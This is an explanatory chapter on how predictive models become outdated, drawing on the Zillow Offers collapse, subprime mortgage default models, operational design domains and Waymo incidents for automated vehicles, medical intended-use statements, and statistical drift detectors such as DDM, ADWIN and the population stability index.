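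## Case studies of pricing and credit models that failed

The pandemic also disrupted the American housing market, where the property website Zillow was using price forecasts to decide which homes to buy and resell. Zillow opened this service, Zillow Offers, in 2018 and announced its closure in November 2021 after heavy losses. The company blamed its forecasts, but investors who sued it alleged that managers had raised offers above what the forecasts supported. Zillow's account could involve an outdated process model in the forecasting program, while the investors' account could involve one in the managers' understanding of the market.

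### How Zillow Offers set its prices

Much of the public detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's ruling in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). To decide whether the investors' case could continue, the judge had to assume that their factual claims were true. The claims about the inside of the company are therefore allegations, some of them from unnamed former employees. According to the investors, each purchase went through five steps:

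1. **Estimate:** Zillow began with the Zestimate, its statistical estimate of a home's current value. Once an owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the figure.
2. **Forecast:** Computer models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.
3. **Offer:** Zillow used these figures to make the owner an offer.
4. **Purchase and renovation:** If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home and repaired it.
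5. **Resale:** Zillow listed the home on the open market, and the sale price showed whether the forecast had been right.

In February 2021 Zillow removed the pricing expert from the initial offer in some markets, so it relied more heavily on the program.

On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) told investors that the business had depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. The company had aimed to keep its average result per home within 2% of break-even. It learned its result on each home only after reselling it, but other people's sales could have shown a slowdown while Zillow's own homes were still awaiting repairs. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2021, describes a database of more than 135 million homes that includes sales records.

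### Losses in a rising market

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow earned 5.76% more than break-even on its homes, before interest. For the fourth quarter, it expected a loss of 5% to 7%. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, explained that the forecasts had not kept up with rapid price growth in the first half of the year. Prices kept rising in the second half, but much more slowly.

Zillow's losses therefore involved concept drift, as in the earlier house-price example, but did not require prices to fall as they did there. Suppose a home is worth 400,000 and the program expects its value to rise 1.5% a month for five months, to about 430,900. If the value rises only 0.5% a month, the home sells for about 410,100. A firm whose offer would break even at the forecast price loses about 20,800, or 5% of the sale price.

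Zillow also bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its inventory grew from $0.49 billion at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion on 30 September 2021, according to its *Reported Consolidated Results*.

When it announced the closure on 2 November, Zillow (2021) wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Zillow said it was closing the operation because house prices had proved far less predictable than it had anticipated. It planned to cut about a quarter of its jobs, which would be at least 1,600 based on the workforce of more than 6,400 reported by Michigan Public, or about 2,000 based on the roughly 8,000 reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

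The time between buying and reselling a home added to Zillow's losses. RISMedia (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Zillow owned around 9,800 homes and had 8,200 under contract. At the third quarter's rate of sale, the company would have needed nearly ten months to sell the 9,800, well beyond the three to six months that its forecasts covered.

The second delay came between agreeing to buy a home and completing the purchase. Most of the additional loss expected in the fourth quarter was on homes that Zillow had agreed to buy but did not yet own, and that it already expected to resell for less than it would pay. The company had updated its process model by then, but it was still completing purchases agreed to under the old one. Faster retraining would have shortened the period in which Zillow made bad offers, but would not have changed contracts already signed.

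The write-down was based on forecasts from that autumn, which seem to have been too pessimistic. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. The announced figures therefore probably overstate what Zillow eventually lost on these homes, though its offers were clearly too high.

### Four possible causes of the loss

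An outdated forecast is only one way to lose money on a house. If a firm aims to break even, its loss on one home is

loss = (V̂ − V) + (Ĝ − G) + (C − Ĉ) + m

Here V is the home's current value, G is the growth in its value before resale, and C is the cost of repairing, holding and selling it. Hats mark the firm's estimates, and m is any amount that managers add to the offer. A forecast that lags a slowing market makes the second term positive. The other terms correspond to the rival explanations: sellers who know more than the firm, renovation problems, and managers who want to buy more homes.

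#### Sellers who know more than the buyer

Owners know about damp walls and noisy neighbours that a pricing program may miss. Suppose the program cannot distinguish between two kinds of home and values them all at 400,000, when half are worth 420,000 and half 380,000. Its valuations are right on average, but if only the owners of the worse homes accept offers at that price, the firm loses 20,000 on every purchase, a problem economists call adverse selection.

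*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) examines firms that use algorithms to buy homes. These firms attract sellers with quick offers, which leave less time to learn about the home. According to a co-author's summary for Columbia Business School, a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to attract mainly problematic or overpriced homes, after which the firms' market share collapses. The method works best for newer, standardised homes in places where homes sell easily.

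Zillow's errors were in this range. According to its annual report, half of its estimates were wrong by more than 2.65% for homes already listed for sale, and by more than 7.26% for other homes. The second figure is probably more relevant, since owners who asked Zillow for an offer were often deciding whether to list. The pricing experts would have corrected some of these errors.

The timing is hard to explain by adverse selection, though. Owners also knew about defects such as damp walls in the second quarter, when Zillow made money. Adverse selection would have had to become much worse within a few months, perhaps because Zillow had removed the expert from some initial offers or because local owners noticed the slowdown first. The study by Buchak and colleagues does not settle this because its data cover only 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB.

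Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers. Adverse selection could explain this, but so could offers that were too low for most people. Unlike a lender, Zillow could have tested these explanations by comparing its refused offers with later sale prices, because a home whose owner refuses an offer often sells to someone else at a price that is usually on record.

#### Renovation delays

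Zillow paused new offers in October 2021 and at first blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In its closure announcement, Zillow also attributed the third quarter's low revenue mainly to limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. The investors allege that Zillow caused part of the shortage by asking contractors to renovate more homes for less money until some began to refuse jobs.

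A backlog raises the cost of holding each home. It also makes the forecast less useful, because a four-month prediction doesn't cover a home that takes eight months to sell. But Zillow attributed the write-down to the prices it had paid, so the backlog probably worsened the loss rather than caused it.

### Offers above the program's price

The allegation about Project Ketchup, Zillow's programme to catch up with rival house-buying firms, competes most directly with the stale-model explanation. Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024 but was falling short. The investors allege that it concluded its models were underestimating price growth. In June 2021 it updated the Zestimate to react faster to the market. That summer, managers allegedly added "overlays" that raised offers by an average of 4% to 8%, though the District Court's 2024 order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* gives the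 maximum as 7%.

Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after. It attributed the increase to demand from sellers.

On a home that the program priced at $400,000, an overlay of 4% to 8% adds $16,000 to $32,000. The 5% to 7% loss that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter would be $20,000 to $28,000 on the same home. If the allegation is accurate, the overlays could have caused the whole loss even if the forecast had been perfect.

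The size of the overlays also suggests that the two explanations are connected. Homes sold in the second quarter returned 5.76% above break-even, and Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told an investment conference that a good part of this came from rising prices. If that surplus had continued, an overlay of 4% to 8% would have produced a result between a 1.8% gain and a 2.2% loss, close to the company's target range. Once growth slowed to the program's forecast rate, the same overlay would have caused a loss of 4% to 8%.

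The managers may therefore have been correcting the program with feedback from homes bought months earlier, and their correction became outdated too. This is an inference from the figures. The investors say the managers wanted to buy more homes, and the managers could have had both motives.

Zillow argued in court that overlays were no different from other adjustments to its pricing models. The judge did not accept this argument at that stage, because the complaint described the overlays as human decisions and the models as automated. Retraining the models would not have removed the overlays, because managers added them after the models had set a price.

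### What the lawsuit reveals about the managers

Former employees told the investors' lawyers that staff had discussed the overlays at monthly forecasting meetings and at a company-wide meeting that Rich Barton, the chief executive, attended. According to the complaint, employees received Project Ketchup T-shirts and water bottles. One former employee recalled that in July or August 2021 someone asked Barton about the backlog of homes, and he replied that the company might slow or stop its purchases. Zillow did not pause new offers until October.

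If these accounts are accurate, the managers knew about the overlays and the backlog while the company was still buying quickly, so it would be hard to blame the continued offers on missing feedback. The accounts do not show that the managers expected the overlays to lose money. A manager who believed that prices would keep exceeding the forecasts could still have thought the offers sensible.

The 2022 ruling allowed most of the case to continue, and later rulings concerned whether the investors could sue as a group. In 2026, Zillow was still asking the Supreme Court to review that question (Zillow, 2026). In these rulings, the courts did not decide whether Project Ketchup caused the losses.

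### Opendoor in the same market

Opendoor, a Zillow competitor that also used algorithms to buy homes, went through the same slowdown and stayed in business. Like Zillow, it was buying homes much faster than it sold them. RISMedia reports that Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021, 79% more than in the previous quarter, and sold just under 6,000. Opendoor forecast further growth but warned that the cooling market would affect it.

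Opendoor's purchases that quarter are some evidence that the slowdown did not by itself force a house-buying firm to close. They are also what one would expect if Zillow's overlays had caused much of the damage. But the comparison is weak, because Opendoor had yet to resell most of those homes, and its purchases do not show whether its forecasts were better than Zillow's.

The two companies might also have reached different decisions even with similar losses. Barton told investors that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but could not accept the amount of money at risk if the service grew to 10 or 20 times its size. He thought the service needed to grow that much to be consistently profitable. Zillow also had a profitable advertising business to protect. It therefore closed the service partly because of the errors it might make in future, not only those it had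 already made.

### Mortgage models and lenders' incentives

Zillow is a single company, and its managers' motives are in dispute. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines many more cases to show how a change in people's incentives can make a model outdated. It covers US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. All the loans in the data were securitised, meaning that lenders had sold them to investors in bundles.

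A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has good reason to investigate the borrower. A lender that sells the loan passes much of that risk to investors, who see only what the lender reports, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives examples of what investors do not see, including how secure the borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming. Rajan and colleagues call such details "soft information".

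They argue that as securitisation grew, lenders increasingly approved loans that looked good on the reported figures, even when the unreported information was bad. Let x be the reported figures and s the soft information. The default rate that a statistical model learns is then

P(default | x, loan made) = Σ P(default | x, s) P(s | x, loan made)

where the sum runs over the possible values of s. Even if every borrower's own risk stays the same, the left-hand side changes when lenders become less careful about s.

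Suppose that, among borrowers with the same reported figures, 4% of those with secure jobs default and 16% of those with insecure jobs do. While lenders ask about jobs, 90% of their loans go to people with secure jobs, and 5.2% of the loans default. If lenders stop asking and only half of their loans go to people with secure jobs, 10% default. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 5.2%. The lender whose officers asked about savings had the same hidden-information problem, but here the officers stay and their incentives change.

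Rajan and colleagues looked for the effect in two ways. First, they tested how well a loan's interest rate predicted default. A lender that uses soft information charges a higher rate to a borrower with an insecure job, so the rate reflects some of what the lender knows. As securitisation increased, the interest rate became a worse predictor, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using soft information.

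They also fitted a default model to loans from a period of low securitisation and applied it to loans from a period of high securitisation. The model systematically underpredicted defaults among borrowers for whom soft information was more valuable. This pattern supports their explanation better than a general rise in defaults would, but it isn't conclusive, because borrowers whose reported figures are a poor guide to their risk may also suffer more when the economy or house prices weaken.

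Mortgage default models also appear to have failed in an earlier period, when private securitisation hardly existed. Such models can therefore fail without changed incentives, which may be only part of the explanation for the later failure.

#### Why refitting would not have been enough

Refitting the model to the same variables would have helped somewhat. In the example, once enough of the new loans had defaulted, the refitted model would predict the 10% rate. But those defaults reflect how lenders behaved when they made the loans. If the share of borrowers with secure jobs has since fallen to 30%, the newest loans will default at 12.4%, but the model will still predict 10%.

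The refitted model also predicts the same default rate for careful and careless lenders. Suppose one lender still asks about jobs and its loans default at 5.2%. The model predicts 10% for them because their reported figures are the same as those of other loans, so investors who rely on it will pay no more for these loans than for anyone else's. The careful lender then has a financial reason to stop asking, and if it does, the average default rate rises further. This is the Lucas critique applied to lending, because using the model influences the behaviour that its parameters summarise.

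A better repair would change the information the model receives or lenders' incentives, which more frequent training on the reported figures does not do. If lenders reported job security reliably, the shift towards insecure borrowers would appear in the model's inputs as a covariate shift, which it could handle with its existing weights. Alternatively, investors could require lenders to keep part of each loan, so that they still had a reason to check borrowers.

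### How far two failures can be generalised

These cases show that the mechanisms occur in practice. Zillow kept buying homes after it had revised its forecast because it had already signed the contracts. In the mortgage market, the same recorded figures came to mean something different as lenders changed their behaviour.

Case studies cannot show how often outdated models lead to disaster. Zillow's records became public because it was a listed company with a large loss and angry shareholders, and researchers examined subprime lending closely because so many of the loans failed. Suppose that 100 firms use equally outdated models and five suffer a public disaster. Someone who reads only case studies will see only those five. The mortgage study avoids part of this problem because it covers many loans, but they all come from one country and one lending boom.

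The cases also don't show what would have happened otherwise, since nobody ran Zillow Offers through the same summer without the managers' overlays. Zillow's internal records might allow an estimate if they include the program's price, the overlay and the eventual sale price for each home. Homes bought without an overlay would show the combined effect of forecast errors and adverse selection. Comparing homes bought in the same city and month with small and large overlays would help to show how much the managers added to the loss.

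## Operational design domains: stated limits of validity and what road investigations show

Zillow could have written down in advance the market conditions in which it trusted its forecasts, and stopped buying when those conditions ended. Engineers of automated vehicles do something similar when they define an operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes its definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". An ODD can limit the weather, places and times of day in which the system operates, or require that certain traffic or road features be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, at up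 to 25 miles per hour.

The importance of the ODD varies with the level of automation. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the technical equivalent of J3016's 2021 edition, describes six levels. At Level 2, a person supervises the system continuously. At Level 3, a person must take over on request, typically within several seconds. A Level 4 vehicle must reach safety by itself when it leaves its ODD, and a Level 5 vehicle is not limited to an ODD.

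### How ISO 34503 structures an ODD

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, such as lanes, junctions and signs, and includes traffic lights even though their state changes. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the vehicle itself.

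Under this standard, leaving a restriction out of an ODD widens it. A designer who permits "rain" without qualification permits rain of any intensity. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the ODD must state the limit, which in ISO's example is 2.5 millimetres an hour. Permitting a zone likewise permits everything inside it that the designer has not excluded.

ISO distinguishes the ODD, which is a specification of the vehicle, from the target operational domain, which is the conditions that occur where the vehicle will work. It acknowledges that no practical ODD will list everything that can happen there. The current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The vehicle can compare these conditions with the ODD to check whether it is within its written limits.

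### A small ODD for a shuttle bus

Suppose a university runs a driverless Level 4 shuttle around its campus. Its engineers might write the following ODD.

| Group | Attribute | Permitted | Live check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | The mapped campus route | Satellite position, lidar |
| Scenery | Traffic lights | Working | Camera |
| Environment | Rain | Below 2.5 mm an hour | Rain sensor |
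| Environment | Light | Daylight, above 1,000 lux | Light sensor |
| Environment | Connection | Control room replied in the last 5 seconds | Data link |
| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 25 km/h when dry, 15 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors |
| Dynamic | Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars | Camera, lidar |

Several times a second, the shuttle evaluates

inside = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ C₇

where each C is one row of the table and ∧ means "and". A single false row puts the shuttle outside its ODD, and the engineers must specify what it does next. If it is going 20 km/h when rain begins, it only has to slow down. If the rain passes the limit, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the circumstances, this can mean stopping in lane, pulling out of traffic or returning to the depot.

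A shuttle should respond before it reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, and the rain is at 2.0 and rising by 0.5 a minute. The shuttle has one minute before the rain reaches the limit, and at 15 km/h it needs 48 seconds to reach a stop 200 metres away. If it waits for the limit, it may have to halt in the road. ISO therefore calls for monitoring that forecasts an exit early enough for the vehicle to respond, although the standard leaves the detailed monitoring requirements to others. A designer can also allow a short period of heavy rain, such as two minutes, so that a brief shower does not end the service.

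Some rows are much harder to check than others. A rain sensor gives a number, but a program that decides whether a traffic light is working is probably a learned model itself. The National Academies point out that such a detector makes errors of its own. To train one, engineers must collect examples of the ways a vehicle can leave its ODD and choose a threshold that catches nearly all exits without too many false alarms. They cannot check before deployment whether their examples cover the exits that will occur.

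### Permitted conditions and training data

An operational design domain (ODD) is a set of permitted conditions, while a training distribution also has a density, which describes how often each condition occurs in the data. Even a simple vehicle's ODD might have five attributes with ten possible values each, which gives 100,000 combinations. A million training examples spread evenly would provide ten for each combination, but real records are uneven. If the heaviest permitted rain, the dimmest permitted light and a crowded crossing each appear in 1% of examples, independently of one another, all three appear together about once in a million examples, even though the ODD permits that combination as fully as a dry, bright, empty road.

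A vehicle can therefore become less safe without leaving its ODD, because covariate shift can occur within it. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in common conditions and 20% in rare ones. If rare conditions make up 1% of driving, it misses about 0.3% overall. If a wet autumn raises their share to 10%, it misses about 2.1%, seven times as many, even though every row of the table still holds.

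Concept drift can also happen within the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose cyclists gave way to an automated shuttle in 95% of encounters during the months when engineers collected the training data. Regular cyclists then learn that the shuttle always brakes for them, and soon cyclists give way in only 60% of encounters. The weather, the route and the permitted road users are all the same, so the ODD check passes, but the shuttle's predictions about cyclists are now wrong. The change is also performative in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because the shuttle's own caution caused it.

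ISO lets designers add attributes, so the engineers could write "cyclists give way at least 90% of the time" into the ODD. That would record an assumption previously found only in the weights. But no sensor can measure that rate at the moment of a decision. The operator would have to count what cyclists did over many encounters, so this row belongs to the slow loop, like any other outcome monitoring.

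### Guidance that connects the two

Aviation and road-vehicle guidance aims to match training data to the operational design domain (ODD). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning distinguishes a whole system's operating conditions from the ODD of its learned component, which might include image brightness or blur. Under this guidance, data should be complete, meaning they cover the ODD, and representative, meaning their distribution resembles the one in operation. The agency has since begun to develop the guidance into formal proposals.

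The demands for representative data and complete data conflict. In the shuttle example, a representative set of a million cases has one that combines heavy rain, dim light and a crowded crossing, but a complete set needs many more. The National Academies describe a way around this conflict, in which engineers divide the domain into scenarios, set a required accuracy for each, and collect training data until the model reaches it. Success in common scenarios then no longer makes up for errors in rare ones. The model's uncertainty estimates still depend on an assumed distribution of operating conditions, so someone has to update the estimates as conditions change.

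Under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers similarly set requirements for the data set itself, derived partly from the ODD, and continue safety work after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around a safety case, a structured argument in which every safety claim needs supporting evidence, as the National Academies explain. Its safety performance indicators show whether a claim still holds in service. Of the mechanisms in these documents, these indicators come closest to a check on an outdated process model. For example, a safety case could include the claim that cyclists give way, with the rate at which they are observed to do so as the indicator.

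None of this guidance removes the need for data on new outcomes, because a data set can be complete and representative on the day of approval and still describe a relation that changes the next month. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A vehicle could satisfy all three parts and still have the problem with the cyclists, because its defined conditions did hold.

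### Driver assistance on the wrong roads

Some of the earliest official findings about ODDs concern cars that did not enforce them. In Florida, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove under a lorry crossing a highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. Tesla's instructions described controlled-access roads, where lorries do not cross. The board recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

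Tesla's position was that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable to use. The level definitions partly support this, since they make the driver responsible for supervision at Level 2. But it makes the whole ODD check depend on the driver's process model. A driver may not know that crossing traffic matters, and months of good steering on a road with junctions suggest to the driver that the road is suitable. This condition is unusually easy for a machine to check, because a satellite position and a map can distinguish a motorway from a road with crossing traffic.

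### The San Francisco power cut

For driverless taxis, the operating company is responsible for checking that conditions are within the system's stated limits and for ending automated driving when they are not. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo taxis stopped at junctions across the city with their hazard lights flashing.

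Waymo first said, in Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), that the scale of the outage had left cars stationary for longer than usual. According to its later account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm their choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and cars waited in the road for replies.

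A modest increase in demand can turn a harmless queue like this into a severe one. If 20 employees each take one minute per request, they can answer 20 requests a minute. In a neighbourhood outage that produces five requests a minute, nearly every car gets an immediate reply. If a citywide outage produces 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

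Fast Company examined records from several city governments. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of that investigation, reports that the taxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. People had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand, and one taxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. If all the long stops happened at dark signals, there was one for every four or five successful crossings. The ratio at the signals was probably lower, because some cars were stuck behind others.

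At 4 p.m. Waymo told reporters that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused the service at 6 p.m., directed its cars to pull over and later returned them to their depots in waves.

By Waymo's account, its cars had a rule for dark traffic lights and usually applied it. The company's arrangement for supervising the cars was outdated. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during early deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. After this outage, it said it was adjusting them to its current scale. This is an example of what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution, since the fleet grew without a matching change in the procedure. The explanation comes from Waymo itself, but it fits the sequence of events, and nothing in it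 points to outdated training data.

An ODD written for one car would probably not have prevented the backlog. It can permit each car to drive through dark traffic signals, but the hazard comes from hundreds of cars meeting them at once. The engineers could add a condition that remote staff reply within 30 seconds, but when the queue grew, every waiting car would leave its ODD at about the same time. If each one then stopped in its lane, the streets would be just as blocked. Stopping is a safe way for a single car to exit its ODD on a quiet road, but it is an unsafe control action in front of a fire engine.

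A plan for leaving the operational design domain has to cover the whole fleet. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if each car is treated independently. Waymo's main technical fix was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This new input to the fast loop should reduce requests to staff, but it does not by itself provide more staff for a different emergency.

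In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should require evidence that Waymo can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, was already preparing standards for remote drivers.

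### Construction zones on freeways

The clearest regulatory action followed a different failure, in which seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Waymo suspended its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

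These causes need different repairs. In the first, the current state in the car's process model shows a closed lane as open, and an ODD check that uses the same perception will be wrong too. In the second, the car may detect the closure but drive in anyway because it gives more weight to another danger, which a better detector would not correct.

Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

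Rules adopted in April let the DMV target its restriction, which in effect removed freeways from the permitted road types and left the rest of the service running. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department also noted that the new incidents followed corrective action for the same problem. A repair to a learned controller can pass its maker's tests and still fail on the road, as this one did within four months.

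The published facts do not show whether the training data were old, had too few construction zones, or were adequate but used badly by the planner. Sparse data or poor planner priorities would explain the incidents at least as well as drift, because closures are not new to American freeways. Closures could still plausibly make a process model stale, since a map made last week may show a lane as open that is closed tonight.

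Other cases in 2026 also involved uncommon conditions inside the service area. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July, and that some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow. In November, several stalled in San Francisco when heavy rain flooded the streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The mayor's office now considers the taxis reliable in ordinary conditions but weak in unusual ones, and the city uses geofences to keep them away from large events.

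Waymo provides about half a million rides a week, and reporters write about the ones that go wrong. Nobody has published how many construction zones or flooded streets its cars handled correctly, so these cases cannot give a failure rate. But the cars were inside their service area every time, which shows that a boundary on a map is a poor substitute for an operational design domain.

### Intended-use statements for medical devices

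Medicine has an older form of stated limit, called intended use. The maker of a device states what it is for, which patients it is for, and who should operate it in what setting. Regulators judge the evidence against that statement. A sepsis program's statement might read, "Estimates the risk of sepsis in adults on general wards, for use by clinicians together with other findings."

The maker uses this statement, like an ODD, to decide which data to collect, but the statement is enforced differently. Software can check a patient's age, but most of the statement depends on clinicians reading and following it, and they may have good reasons to go beyond it. When doctors began to implant pacemakers in children, which fell outside the assumptions of the original hazard analysis, the devices could not detect the change.

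Like an ODD, the imaginary statement can be satisfied even when the program is outdated. In April 2020 the patients on Michigan's wards were still adults and clinicians were still reading the scores alongside other findings, so every condition in the statement held. If Finlayson and colleagues are right that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed, the program was outdated even though clinicians were using it as intended.

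### Bounding a general-purpose language model

An operational design domain (ODD) is much harder to define for a general-purpose language model than for an automated vehicle. The model accepts any text, so its operating conditions can't be reduced to a short list of measurable attributes like rain and speed. The same question about a drug dose can come from a nurse, a novelist or a frightened parent, and the prompt may not reveal which. Broad permissions carry the same risk as in ISO 34503, because allowing "health questions" allows all of them. Developers publish usage policies, but these mostly list forbidden purposes, while an ODD has to state where there is evidence that the system works.

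One proposal is to limit the application and keep the model general. The hiking assistant that Hong, Timperley and Kästner analysed could be restricted to questions about trails in its database, and to times when it has a same-day report on trail conditions. Otherwise it would decline to answer and give the park's telephone number. Ordinary code can check the date of the report. Checking the topic is harder, because a second model has to decide whether a question is about trails, and that model has the same weakness as the detector for broken traffic lights. Users can also phrase questions in ways the designers never tested. A company that chose a general model for its flexibility would also lose much of that flexibility.

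A second approach limits what the system can do. An assistant might be able to read the trail database and book a campsite for up to 50 dollars, but not delete records. These limits are the easiest to enforce because they do not depend on interpreting the user's words. They help little when the answer itself causes harm. A hiker who follows a recommendation onto a washed-out path is in danger even though the assistant only produced text.

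Developers could also set a limit based on time by requiring the system to look up anything that might have changed since its knowledge cutoff. This limit addresses outdated training data most directly. But the model may get no sign that a fact is out of date, as with the programming agents that Cipollone and colleagues describe, so someone has to decide in advance which facts could change.

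## Experiments on drift detectors

Checks against an operational design domain cover only the conditions engineers thought to list. A drift detector, a statistical test on live data, can also respond to changes nobody anticipated. Some detectors count a model's errors, so they work only once outcomes are known. Others compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones, so they give results at once but can raise alarms for harmless changes.

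### Counting errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a classifier's error rate. As each outcome arrives, it calculates the error rate p over all t cases since monitoring began, together with the standard deviation

s = √(p(1 − p)/t)

which measures how far p typically strays by chance. It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm at p_min + 3s_min.

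Suppose a model's lowest error rate was 10%, after 400 cases. Then s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, so the warning comes at 13% and the alarm at 14.5%. If the true error rate jumps to 20%, the warning typically comes after about 75 more cases and the alarm after about 180.

A long record of few errors makes DDM slower to detect drift, because the old cases dilute the new errors. After 4,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the alarm level is only 11.4%, but DDM takes about 420 cases to reach it after the same jump.

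ADWIN (adaptive windowing) reduces this problem by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the error rates before and after many possible split points. If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the oldest results until the difference disappears. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. In the simplest version, the difference must exceed

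ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here n is the number of results in the window, n_old and n_new are the numbers on each side of the split, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 800 older results, 200 newer ones and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.19, so a rise from 10% to 30% would count as drift, but a rise to 20% would not without more results. Practical versions use a tighter limit that accounts for the variability of the results.

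### What a 30-day label delay does

Suppose the model makes 20 decisions a day and has made 400 when its error rate jumps from 10% to 20%. If outcomes arrive the same day, DDM raises its alarm after about nine days. In that time the model makes about 180 decisions, with about 18 more errors than it would have made at the old error rate.

If each outcome takes 30 days to arrive, the detector raises an alarm about 39 days after the change, after 780 decisions and 78 additional errors. For the first 30 days, every outcome that arrives belongs to a decision made before the change, so the monitored error rate looks normal.

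More cases do not shorten this delay. At 200 decisions a day, DDM needs only about one day of new outcomes, but the alarm still comes on day 31. By then the model has made 6,200 decisions and about 620 extra errors.

A short disturbance can end before the detector raises an alarm. If the error rate is high for only ten days, the alarm still comes on day 39, about four weeks after conditions returned to normal. A team that then retrained on the disturbed period would fit the model to conditions that no longer exist. A lender could shorten the delay by counting missed payments instead of defaults, but the relationship between missed payments and defaults can also drift, as it did when lenders let borrowers postpone payments during the pandemic.

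### Comparing inputs and outputs

A common check on inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which credit-scoring teams often use. An analyst divides an input into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of training cases in bin i and qᵢ is the share of live cases. Suppose half the applicants in the training data were under 40, and 70% of current applicants are. The younger bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067, and the older bin contributes −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102. The PSI is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are minor and values above 0.25 are large.

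The rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten equal bins and only 90 live cases, the PSI averages about 0.1 even if nothing has changed. The PSI also doesn't detect changes within a bin. If the younger applicants' average age fell from 35 to 22, the PSI in the two-bin example would stay the same.

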